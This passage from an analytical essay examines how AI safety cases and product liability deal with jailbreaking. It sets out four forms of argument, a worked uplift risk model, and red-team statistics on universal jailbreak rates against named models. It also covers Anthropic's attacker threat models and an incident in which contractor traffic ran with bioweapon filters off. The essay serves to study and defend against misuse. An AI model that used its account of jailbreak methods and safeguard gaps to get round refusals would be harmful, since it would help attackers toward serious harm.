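| A stranger tampers with a product and its user is hurt | The claim may fail, as in *Elsroth* | Depends largely on whether the tampering was foreseeable | Full liability if weak protection made the product defective |

### Foreseeability after the event

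In principle, a jury should judge what the manufacturer could have foreseen at the time, but jurors know how the one misuse they hear about ended, and people find it hard to ignore what they know. A designer working through Guide 51 has to imagine that misuse among thousands of others, most of which will never hurt anybody.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how knowing the outcome affects people's judgment of a precaution in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They gave another group the same background facts, but added that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. In the first group, 24 per cent wanted the precaution, while 57 per cent of the second group found the city negligent.

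The effect could be strong for jailbreaks, because a prompt that works often looks obvious once somebody has written it down. A jury that hears a lawyer read it aloud may wonder why nobody at the company thought of it. Blocking the prompt after an injury can also weaken the company's defense, because California courts allow the plaintiff in a strict liability case to use the change as evidence that a safer design was possible.

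Liability is sometimes narrower than the standards, even though courts judge with hindsight. In *Robinson*, the court denied compensation for a misuse that any assessor following ISO 12100 would have had to consider. Courts also deal only with injuries that somebody can trace to the product, so a misuse that does a little harm to each of many people may never reach court.

If a company knows that teenagers disguise questions about self-harm as fiction, leaving this out of its risk file wouldn't help it much in a lawsuit, because a court can find that a reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen the danger anyway. The company may still be tempted to leave it out, since a plaintiff's lawyer can use the file to prove that the company foresaw the danger. But a file that also records the safeguards the company tried and its reasons for stopping there at least shows the jury how the decision looked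 before anyone was hurt.

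## How can a safety case deal with jailbreaking?

A safety case can deal with jailbreaking in at least four ways. The developer can state an assumption that excludes jailbreaking, estimate how much harm jailbreaks will cause in a year, argue that a jailbreak takes more effort than a given attacker can manage, or accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and argue that it can catch them in time. An exclusion is enough only if jailbreakers can do little harm or somebody else deals with them. For a capable public chatbot, the developer will probably need the other three together.

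A safety case doesn't need to address jailbreaking if the model couldn't help with the harm even when it answered every request freely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case and distinguishes it from one that relies on safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic still argued this way for its less capable models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had already decided that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

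### Four forms of the argument

| Form | Top-level claim | Evidence needed | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The model is acceptably safe for users who don't try to defeat its safeguards | Tests with ordinary requests, and a reason to think the assumption is realistic | A harmful answer to an ordinary request |
| Frequency | Jailbreaks will cause less than a stated amount of harm a year | Estimates of attackers, attempts, successes and the harm from each success | More harm than the estimate allows, or inputs that turn out too low |
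| Effort | A stated kind of attacker would need more than a stated amount of time, money or skill | Tests by people at least as capable as that attacker | One such person succeeding for less, or a working jailbreak that anyone can copy |
| Response | Some jailbreaks will succeed, but the developer will stop them before the harm passes a stated limit | Detection rates, repair times and the time an attacker needs | Harm that happens faster than the response, or a jailbreak that the developer doesn't notice |

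A successful jailbreak can't falsify an exclusion argument. It shows only that the assumption doesn't hold for that user.

Frequency claims are hard to falsify for a different reason. If a developer claims that jailbreaks will cause one disaster in a thousand years, ten years without one are almost no evidence for the claim, because there would be a 90 per cent chance of that even if the true rate were one in a hundred years. Analysts therefore have to check the inputs to the estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos, 2025) presents nine models that break a cyberattack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm.

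### One chatbot, four arguments

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has safeguards meant to stop it from helping inexperienced criminals write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The numbers in this example are invented.

In the exclusion form, the developer claims that the chatbot won't help anyone write ransomware as long as they don't try to get round its refusals. The developer tests this with 10,000 plainly worded requests, and the chatbot refuses them all. But the claim doesn't cover a criminal who rewords the request after the first refusal, and the safeguard is mainly meant to stop such people.

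In the frequency form, the claim is that jailbreaks will lead to fewer than five extra ransomware attacks a year. The developer estimates that 2,000 criminals a year will try, that one in 20 will get past the safeguards, and that one in 50 of those will carry out an attack they couldn't have managed otherwise:

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2 a year

The developer hasn't shown that next year will resemble the year behind the estimates, and one published prompt could make them far too low.

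For the effort form, the developer claims that a criminal without specialist skills would need more than 40 hours to find a jailbreak that works for most ransomware requests. Twenty skilled testers try for 40 hours each, and none succeeds. This result does not show that 40 hours would deter a criminal, that a twenty-first tester would also have failed, or that nobody will find a jailbreak and share it.

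In the response form, the developer claims that it will block any working jailbreak before a criminal can finish the ransomware. A criminal needs three weeks of help, and the developer has taken an average of four days to notice a jailbreak and three to block it, but these averages include only the jailbreaks it noticed. Published accounts of disrupted misuse have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. These cases are good evidence that detection sometimes works, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how many operations the company missed.

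A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes depends heavily on the testers' methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI made its cost estimates. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, then 500 combinations that experts had put together. On Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject, compared with 77 per cent of the experts' combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 and 46 per cent. A developer that tested only random combinations would badly underestimate what an expert attacker could do.

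Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 combinations tested were a fair sample, finding no universal jailbreak among them would be statistically consistent with up to about three in 1,000 working, or about 300,000 combinations overall. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to the model's answers, which a determined attacker would probably use.

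### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could turn the effort its testers needed into an estimate of harm. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't add more than a threshold T of expected large-scale harm. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The argument runs as follows:

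1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Skilled testers try to get these requests answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of answers against the time spent getting round the safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, because that would interrupt their work. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time whenever a tester would have lost one.
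4. The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time a novice would have to spend on evading safeguards to get r requests answered.
5. It puts E(r) into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds.

The model calculates the yearly risk as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. Safeguards change only p(t). If an unprotected model answers Q of a novice's requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant, subtracts R for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with T.

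A simplified case with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and that a novice needs 60 answers and can use one a day. Anyone who gets all 60 has a 10 per cent chance of success, and nobody else has any. Half of the novices would keep going for 60 days, so an unprotected assistant leads to:

20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 success a year

If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, and only one novice in ten would keep going for 120, the figure falls to:

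20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 successes a year

If novices would succeed 0.05 times a year without the assistant, the assistant adds 0.15 successes a year. In this model the safeguards work by making most people give up, so they don't have to make success impossible.

The developer must also keep the estimate up to date. In the plan proposed by Clymer and colleagues, the developer keeps testing after release, using testers who search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It must correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attempts take a long time. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak and one to deal with it.

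The example combines all four forms. It assumes that all the attackers are novices, estimates how many attempts they make, measures the effort they need, and relies on the developer's response if the safeguards fail.

### Where is the example weakest?

Its weakest inputs come from expert judgement. The result is proportional to both a and D, so if the experts underestimate the number of attempts tenfold, the estimate is ten times too low, however carefully the testers worked. For several of the claims, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution when a decision depends on its details.

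The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. But news of a working jailbreak could easily attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. In the simplified case, a jailbreak that removed the extra 60 days would return the figure to one success a year. If it also doubled the number of attempts, there would be two a year.

Another assumption is that the testers are more competent than the average novice. That may well be true, but a novice can copy a jailbreak from someone more competent than any of the testers. Letting the testers search forums and black markets helps with jailbreaks that are posted publicly or for sale, but not with one that an expert shares privately with a friend.

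The method suits slow harms much better than fast ones. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can act within days, the developer has no time to respond. The paper acknowledges that its argument is difficult to make for such threats and leaves fast harms to future work.

The baseline can matter just as much. The model subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant, which may still contain other chatbots. If a rival chatbot is easy to jailbreak, novices can already get help there, so this assistant appears to add less risk even though its own safeguards are no better. Several developers could each pass the test by pointing to one another's chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring added harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023.

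### Whom do developers claim to withstand?

Anthropic has published detailed statements of which attackers it tries to stop. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a mostly qualitative argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company declined to quantify the risk because it had no solid real-world statistics. It committed to putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths by which individuals could use AI to obtain and use such a weapon.

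In its argument, Anthropic concentrated on people who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and considered seven ways they might get them. The most important was a publicly known universal jailbreak. The others included finding or buying a private jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's exemption and stealing the model. The main analysis provisionally excluded threats that need only brief guidance. Anthropic believed its safeguards would reduce those threats too, but was less sure of this.

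Anthropic used a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons as evidence of how much effort jailbreaking takes. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, only four answered all eight, and each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Twenty testers picked at random from the 339 would have had about a 78 per cent chance of including none of the four, so the twenty testers in the ransomware example would be far too few. Anthropic also acknowledged that the filters it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and might be less robust.

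Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 90-day project, that could still mean 9 to 18 days of access, enough time to ask dozens of questions. The safety case therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's other arguments, such as its finding that most jailbreaks make the answers worse. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also questions the focus on sustained help, since someone stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer.

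In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. It also said that the jailbreaks it found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and that it had given less priority to checking conversations afterward because the results weren't useful enough to act on. Both problems weaken the response part of the argument, but the lack of publicly known universal jailbreaks strengthens the effort part.

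Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for developers to withstand stronger attackers as models become more capable. It separates what the whole industry should achieve from what Anthropic plans to do.

| What the model could do | Attackers the industry should withstand | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Expects to meet this standard, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting |
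| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more uses |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields such as AI | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states | Improve its own testing for jailbreaks, among other measures |

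Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It is therefore not claiming that the existing protections it plans to extend to new weapons will stop a well-resourced team.

In 2025, Anthropic set a different limit for theft of the model. It aimed to withstand criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but excluded state hackers who target the company specifically and insiders with access to the systems that process the model's parameters. It excluded those state hackers partly because it did not expect the model to meaningfully increase what they could already do. That exclusion is sensible if the model can only help with known weapons, but it is a poor choice if the model can help experts invent new ones.

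Anthropic now treats capable users as a serious concern. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and refers to suspected state weapons programmes. But its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that the company may in future face actors more sophisticated than its current tests can simulate. A safety case would have little evidence for any claim about how much effort those actors would need to jailbreak a model.

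### When the safeguards are switched off

The example safety case also includes the claim that the developer will keep its safeguards in place. Part of the evidence is that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. Anthropic's experience suggests that outsiders are not the main danger to safeguards.

From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters and logging for traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, and many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its assessment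 of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", partly because there might be similar gaps it didn't know about.

These contractors didn't need a jailbreak, so a test of how long one takes would have revealed nothing about them. A safety case needs separate evidence that the safeguards are running on every route to the model, which the developer could get by regularly sending each route a few requests that the filters should block. Anthropic already did this in February for the main cloud services that offer its models, but its risk report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic did publish the failure, and The Next Web reported in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

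### Does including attackers make safety unprovable?

Some people at Anthropic share part of this worry. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker says the company called its assessment of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 a "risk report" because "safety case" tends to imply, in other fields, rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics, and AI safety hasn't reached that level. Statistics on deliberate misuse don't meet that standard either.

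A safety case has to show only that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, and the developer can describe the attacker as part of that environment. The developer doesn't have to prove that its chatbot will resist every attacker indefinitely, which no developer can do. Manufacturers of burglary-resistant safes make a similarly limited claim when they sell a safe rated to withstand skilled testers with tools for 30 minutes. A burglar might still open the safe after that, so the owner needs an alarm that brings help within half an hour.

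A developer can likewise claim that a novice working alone would need at least 30 hours to find a working jailbreak, and that the developer will detect and block the jailbreak before the novice can use it to do serious harm. Testers can try to disprove each part. The claim should also have an end date, and the developer should withdraw it early if someone publishes a jailbreak or the model becomes more capable. Such a claim gives less assurance than a failure rate based on decades of accidents. If the possible harm is severe enough, the claim may not justify releasing the model. In that case the developer has a reason to restrict the model, but not to leave attackers out of the safety case.

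### Does excluding attackers make the case irrelevant?

For a public chatbot that could help with a weapon, a safety argument that assumes users won't try to get round refusals covers very little of the risk, because the people most likely to cause the harm are the ones who will try. The argument might still be useful evidence about ordinary users, who are far more numerous and can also come to harm.

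Some exclusions are easier to defend. A developer could reasonably exclude jailbreaks that produce only rude jokes, because they do little harm. It could exclude attackers who would gain nothing from the model, which was part of Anthropic's reason for excluding some state hackers. It could also exclude outsiders if only 30 vetted employees can reach the system, provided someone is responsible for access and the safety case still covers those employees.

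The developer should record each exclusion, the reason for it, and who deals with the people it leaves out. It should also check whether the reason still holds. For example, if it assumed there would be few jailbreak attempts, it could count the attempts in its records. In February 2026, Anthropic overlooked its contractors rather than explicitly excluding them. If it had listed them as an exclusion, a reviewer could have asked why an argument about bioweapon filters left out about 50,000 people who were using the models without those filters.
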